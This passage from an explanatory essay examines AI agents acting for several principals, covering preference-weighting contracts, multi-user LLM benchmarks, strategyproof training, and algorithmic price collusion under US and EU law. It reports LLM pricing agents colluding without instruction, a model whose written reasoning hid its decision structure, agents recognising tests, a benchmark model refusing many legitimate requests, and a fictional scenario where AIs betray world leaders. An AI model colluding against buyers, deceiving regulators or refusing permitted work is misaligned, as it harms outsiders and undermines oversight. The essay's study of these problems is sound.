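The first government expects an average weight of 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 12.5, or about 69 per cent. The second expects 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 87.5, which is also about 69 per cent. Both therefore expect to gain influence, although their weights must add up to 100 per cent.

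Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice, such as Alice and Bob's, that rests on contradictory beliefs. They require society to follow unanimity only where people's beliefs are identical. Under this rule, society's beliefs are an average of everyone's beliefs, and its utility is a weighted sum of theirs. With averaged beliefs, the cake is equally likely to be red or green, so the bet is worth 15 to each person and an even split is better. But principals who can refuse to sign will judge the contract by their own beliefs, and both Alice and Bob would choose the bet.

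### Whether the loser would keep the agreement

If both governments make the same forecasts next month and it rains again, the weights become 90 and 10 per cent. After ten wet months in a row, the first government has 59,049 times as much weight as the second. The second government agreed to this rule when it expected dry weather, but it now has good reason to leave. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the contract works only if principals uphold it after the agent has settled their bets.

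A minimum weight would protect the loser but could remove the reason for the bet. In the cake example, the robot gives someone the whole cake only if that person's weight is more than two-thirds. If the contract guaranteed each person a weight of at least 40 per cent, the robot would always split the cake, and each would expect 20 instead of 27.

Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs when they create the agent and still disagree. Without this assumption, a government that secretly had excellent weather data could use the rule to take control from one that lacked it. If it shared the data, the other government would probably change its forecast, and the two would have little left to bet on.

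### Language models with several users

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 26 models serve several people at once. The models had to decide which users' instructions to follow and carry them out, share confidential information only with authorised users, and arrange meetings. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models.

| Model | Carries out instructions | Keeps information from unauthorised users | Helps authorised users | Arranges a valid meeting |
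|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 94.2 when the requests were compatible and 86.8 when they clashed. It almost never leaked a secret, but it refused many legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, which would matter to rivals who both confide in the same agent.

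Yang and colleagues attribute these weaknesses partly to training, which usually treats all instructions as coming from one user. They used simulated users and did not test the strongest models now available. They also fixed the priorities in advance so that, for example, the user with more authority prevailed when instructions conflicted. Two rival firms have no such ranking, so they would have to agree on how to weigh their interests before a joint agent could attempt the same task.

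### Verifying a joint agent

Merging removes distrust only if the principals can verify the joint agent, report their preferences truthfully, and give up the power to act outside the agreement. Dai argued that the parties need to verify the joint agent only once, while they are building it, and he thought this much easier than proving which program an existing AI is running.

But watching the construction of a neural network does not reveal what goal it has learned. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, three AIs agree to divide outer space and design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the three AIs need nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run nothing else. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the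 computing power used for AI. Even then, the three AIs are not entirely sure they have given Consensus-1 the right goals. World leaders understand it far less well but trust it anyway, and are eventually betrayed.

Joint construction still has an advantage over inspecting a rival's agent. Both principals can see the training data and code from the beginning, and neither has an incentive to introduce an error that would harm both. But either might introduce an error that favours its own side, and a principal that is much better at building AI could hide it from the other. Merging therefore removes much less distrust between parties of unequal skill.

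### Reporting preferences truthfully

Suppose the two engineering firms ask a joint agent to choose among the first firm's design, a compromise and the second firm's design. Each firm reports its preferences by dividing 100 points among the three, and the agent picks the design with the highest total. The first firm's true values are 50, 40 and 10, and the second's are 10, 40 and 50. If both report truthfully, the compromise wins with 80 points.

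The first firm could instead give all 100 points to its own design. That design would then win with 110 points, against 50 for the second firm's design and 40 for the compromise. If both firms exaggerate, their designs tie and the agent tosses a coin. The table lists the first firm's true payoff, then the second's.

| | Second firm is truthful | Second firm exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| First firm is truthful | 40, 40 | 10, 50 |
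| First firm exaggerates | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

The firms are back in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they share a single agent that does exactly what they designed it to do.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finds the same incentive when several groups pay a company to train one language model for all of them. If the company maximises the groups' total reported satisfaction, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for instance by understating how much it values the answers it likes least.

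Their remedy is to charge each group for the harm its report causes the others. In the design example, the second firm would get 50 if the first took no part. A truthful report from the first firm reduces the second firm's payoff to 40, so the first firm pays 10 and keeps 30. An exaggerated report reduces it to 10, so the first firm pays 40 and keeps only 10, which makes honesty the better choice. But if both firms are honest and pay 10, each ends up with 30, the same as when both exaggerated without payments. They benefit only if the payments cover something they would have had to buy anyway, such as the training. Two governments might also struggle to find an outsider that both would pay.

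Without payments, the prospects are worse. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. It shows that, in the worst case, one dishonest participant can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that a method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare, where k is the number of participants, so at most half for two principals. The proof relies on a theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must always obey the same participant or always choose between the same two options.

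Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed taking the median of the participants' estimated preferences on each feature of an answer, which limits the influence of any extreme report. Under further assumptions, participants gain little by lying. The resulting policy approaches the best possible one as the numbers of participants and comparisons grow, so the method is less useful for two firms than for a large population.

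AIs that merge on their own behalf might avoid the problem by reading each other's utility functions, if they have readable ones. But a firm can still mislead its own agent.

### Giving up the power to leave

A principal that hands over its assets first risks being the only one to do so. The principals can protect against this by programming the joint agent to serve only those that have contributed. If A contributes and B does not, the agent uses A's assets exactly as A would have, so A loses nothing.

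This works for money and computers, but a government cannot transfer its citizens or territory. Critch and Russell note that principals usually continue to exist in the world where their agent acts, and leave this problem for future work. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, notes in its summary of Critch's result that the result does not account for what each party could get without an agreement. For example, the second government might accept a weight of 10 per cent while it had no alternative, then leave once it could build its own AI.

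Human control also makes it harder to merge agents. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that people can shut down or change could not merge with one that lacks this feature or has it in a different form. A partial solution is to allow changes to the joint agent only if all its principals consent. The principals would share control, but any one of them could prevent the others from correcting a serious mistake.

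Even a government that sincerely accepts these terms may be unable to bind its successors. Suppose the second country elects new leaders after two wet months. They inherit a weight of 10 per cent because their predecessors made poor forecasts, and they control the dam on their side of the border. If they can seize the dam, the first country's government cannot rely on the agreement, but if the joint agent can stop them, their predecessors have left the second country's voters unable to change its water policy.

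The governments could limit the damage by giving the joint agent a narrow task and a fixed term, and by each depositing money that it forfeits if it leaves early. Critch and Russell's examples include modest systems, such as an office assistant for a team and robots for a family, although their larger aim is to give nations an alternative to racing each other to build powerful AI. A five-year agreement on one reservoir is much easier to accept than a permanent merger, but the governments would have to bargain separately over everything else and renegotiate the weights when the term ended.

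## Cooperation that harms outsiders

The principals who build a joint agent decide whose interests it serves, and it gives no weight to anyone they leave out. Separate agents that bargain well can have the same effect, since their deal may benefit both principals while harming people who took no part in the talks. Conitzer and Oesterheld's research agenda is about achieving cooperation, but they mention pricing as an exception because the public generally wants firms to compete.

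### A cartel as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are two rival hotels. Cooperating means keeping the room price high, and defecting means undercutting the other hotel. The payoffs are the same as before, so two faithful agents undercut each other, which is bad for the hotels but good for their guests.

The two-seller market described earlier, where the price in dollars is 12 minus the number of units sold, shows how much buyers can lose. Suppose each agent can sell three or four units. The buyers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay.

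| Units sold by each firm | Price | Sellers' profits | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $18, $18 | $18 |
| 4 and 3 | $5 | $20, $15 | $24.50 |
| 4 and 4 | $4 | $16, $16 | $32 |

Each seller earns more by selling four units whatever the other does, so this is also a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the sellers cooperate and sell three each, they gain $4 between them and the buyers lose $14.

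Cartels often fail because courts will not enforce their agreements and each member can profit by cheating. The European Commission (2026), in guidelines on the abuse of market power, lists what firms need to coordinate without an agreement:

- a shared understanding of the terms
- a way to see whether the others are keeping to them
- a credible deterrent against breaking them
- no competitors or customers strong enough to upset the arrangement.

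Code transparency could provide both the monitoring and the deterrent. If both hotels submit DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, neither gains by switching to a program that undercuts the other. The cartel therefore needs no court, meeting or later dealings to enforce it. The hotels would still have to agree on prices, and a new hotel outside the arrangement could undercut them both.

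### Evidence on pricing algorithms

Pricing algorithms may keep prices high even if they cannot read each other's code. Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied programs that set prices repeatedly and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept of algorithmic collusion to around 2015 and credits the 2020 study with making it a major topic.

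*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews evidence from real markets. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software had just found a better price for its owner, one adopter should have been enough to raise margins. The result suggests that the programs were responding to each other, although the evidence is weaker because the stations chose whether to adopt the software. Other research in the review found that prices rise for all sellers when only some can change prices faster, so software can also raise prices without two similar programs. Theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion becomes harder as the number of firms grows.

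Researchers have since studied language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues asked whether and why such agents reach high prices without instructions to collude. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in simulated markets with two and three firms. Even the model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions kept prices above the Nash equilibrium in both markets. Language models can also divide a market instead of raising a common price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment where firms run by language models with lasting memory came to specialise in different products, although they could not talk to each other.

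Such coordination may be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. In the hotel example, as in the repeated game described earlier, high prices last only if each hotel values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. A less patient hotel undercuts its rival, even if the rival is very patient. Two DupocBots would keep prices high however impatient their owners were, because each responds to the other's program before any price takes effect. Code transparency could therefore remove an obstacle to collusion that now protects buyers.

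### The law on shared pricing software

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only where firms have made an agreement. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, became the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price-fixing by algorithm go ahead. Hotel guests alleged that casino-hotels in Atlantic City gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to the same software, which used everyone's data to recommend a price to each hotel. The hotels allegedly accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations. According to the complaint, their occupancy fell by 8 per cent between 2017 and 2019, while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent.

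The court reasoned that if a person may not collect rivals' secrets and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either. At this stage judges assume the allegations are true, and the guests still have to prove that the hotels colluded. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) contrasts the decision with a 2025 ruling in which another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among US courts that a claim can survive if the software pooled competitors' sensitive, non-public data, but that claims of an agreement among its users are otherwise likely to fail.

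The US government has set similar limits for RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that, under their settlement, RealPage may not use competing landlords' non-public data to calculate a rent, with limited exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.

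States have gone further, with mixed results. The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) covers any method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that the law makes no exception for tools that use only public data. Two firms whose agents run on the same commercial language model and look up each other's prices might therefore fall within the definition. They would break the law only if they used the model as part of a conspiracy or if one of them coerced others into following the model's recommendations. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that in New York, a federal court has blocked part of a law on algorithmic rent-setting.

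European law has the clearest implications for agents that read each other. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD, explains that a firm may not reveal to a competitor how it has decided to act if this has the object or effect of distorting normal competition. Competitors can break this rule by exchanging information through a common algorithm. If a firm receives such information and stays in the market, EU courts presume that it uses the information unless it publicly distances itself from the exchange or reports it. The firm is also responsible for what its software does, because the law treats an algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee.

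A pricing agent's program shows in detail how its owner has decided to set prices. Two competing hotels would therefore take a serious legal risk in Europe by letting their agents read each other's programs, even if the agents never discussed a price. Publishing the programs might not reduce that risk, since EU law can also treat public announcements as signals to competitors.

Competition law is much harder to apply to agents that learn to keep prices high without any contact. EU law allows firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, and US law does not treat parallel prices alone as proof of an agreement. The European Commission expects that algorithms may lead it to find more often that several firms hold a dominant position together. But holding a dominant position is not itself illegal, and the Commission's guidelines concern conduct that shuts out competitors. High prices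 alone do not shut out competitors.

### Third countries and people with weak agents

Governments can also cooperate at someone else's expense, and usually no competition authority can stop them. Suppose the river flows out of the two governments' shared reservoir into a third country. Holding back more water would be worth $10 million to each government but cost the third country $100 million. Their joint agent would hold it back, because both of its principals would gain and it serves no one else. The third country might have been better off when the two governments distrusted each other and could not agree on a plan.

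If the third country could read the joint agent's code, it could predict the loss but would gain no power to prevent it. It could offer the two governments $40 million to release the water, which would leave all three better off than if the governments held it back. But the two governments would then earn more from the power to cut off the water than from the water itself, which would give them a reason to look for other threats to make.

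Many people affected by a deal have no agent. The European Commission observes that numerous, dispersed buyers are less likely to be able to resist a powerful seller. Each hotel guest loses too little to justify a long negotiation, even if guests as a group lose more than the hotels gain.

Having an agent may not be enough to protect people. In Project Deal, weak agents got worse prices than strong ones even though nobody was colluding. *Institutional AI* describes research by Affonso (2026) on a further danger, in which online platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in buyers' AI shopping agents. Buyers lose even though the platforms and sellers have not agreed to anything, so a law that requires an agreement would not apply.

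### Letting regulators read the agents

If two agents can read each other's programs, a regulator could demand the same access and run a hotel's program against invented rivals. If the program kept its price high only when the rival program was bound to do the same, that would be strong evidence of a cartel. The hotel guests in Atlantic City had no such access when they sued, and the Third Circuit held that they did not need to explain how the software worked before obtaining evidence about it. The RealPage settlement already provides a monitor for three years and lets the government inspect documents and interview employees.

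Inspecting an agent works best when the agent is a short written program. A regulator that examines a neural network faces the same difficulties as a rival firm, including that some agents recognise when they are being tested. Lee and Park conclude that a regulator cannot rely on reading a language model's written reasoning alone. They found that the most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately, but its stated reasoning did not match the structure of its decisions.

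However, some parties will not negotiate if an outsider can read everything. The inventor in the earlier example would keep his idea to himself if he feared that a regulator's copy would leak, and he and the investor would lose the $6 million gain from their sealed negotiation. The regulator could reduce this risk by placing its own inspection program inside the sealed environment and receiving only a report of suspected violations, but it would have to decide in advance what to look for. Governments would have more to fear, since any inspector that the third country trusted might pass their plans to that country.

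### Limiting what competitors' agents may disclose

A rule that stopped competitors' agents from reading each other would prevent the self-enforcing cartel. It could also prevent useful cooperation, because the engineering firms' project has the same payoffs as the hotels' price-setting. If the firms cannot read each other's programs and have no other way to make their promises credible, each gets 1 instead of 3. The cartel and the project differ in their effects on outsiders, and those effects may not be clear from the programs alone.

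The Third Circuit considered a similar objection from the International Center for Law & Economics, which asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The court accepted the warning against a general ban on shared software, but distinguished between tools that firms use independently and a tool that pools their secrets and coordinates their prices. This distinction would protect many ordinary tools, but not the engineering firms if they had to exchange secret staffing plans to carry out a joint project.

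Narrower rules can preserve some of the benefit. When a property has too little history, RealPage may still use another landlord's data, provided that the owner has no comparable property and the data come from a different metropolitan or similar area. This lets small landlords use the software without pooling data with local rivals. Likewise, the engineering firms could prove that their agents will assign the promised engineers, without revealing what the firms charge other clients.

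Cooperation can also harm outsiders by excluding them from shared information. The European Union cites a pool of insurance claims that helped Irish car insurers detect fraud. Its members held 98 per cent of the market, so an insurer without access could be at a serious disadvantage. Opening the pool to other insurers would preserve its help in detecting fraud, whereas closing it would have made fraud easier.

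Legal uncertainty can deter cooperation even where no rule forbids it. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem. Companies that are unsure whether such collaboration is legal may avoid sharing information that would make their systems safer.

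### Giving outsiders a representative

The most direct remedy is to give affected people an agent in the negotiation. If the buyers in the market above could veto deals between the sellers, they would block the one that costs them $14. With the same veto, the third country's representative would block the plan to hold back water.

A veto can also block good deals. Suppose a new dam would be worth $30 million to each of the two governments and would cost the third country $10 million, for a combined gain of $50 million. All three would gain if the two governments paid the third country $25 million. But its representative could hold out for almost $60 million. If only the third country knew its true loss, it would also have a reason to exaggerate that loss, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem gives reason to expect that some worthwhile projects would then fail.

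Compensation set by an independent body would avoid the veto. The two governments could build the dam if they paid the third country's estimated loss, and they would abandon any project whose harm exceeded its benefit. But the estimate would have to be reasonably accurate. If the body put the loss at $70 million instead of $10 million, the governments would give up a dam worth building. If it put the loss from holding back water at $15 million instead of $100 million, they would hold the water back even though the harm exceeded the benefit.

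A large group such as hotel guests must also decide who instructs its agent. Guests who travel for work may care most about flexible bookings, while families may want the lowest price, so a single agent could serve one group at the other's expense. Giving large customers their own agents would not solve this, because guests without an agent could still pay the cartel's price. The European Commission warns that buyer power may not be enough to restrain a dominant firm if it protects only some customers.
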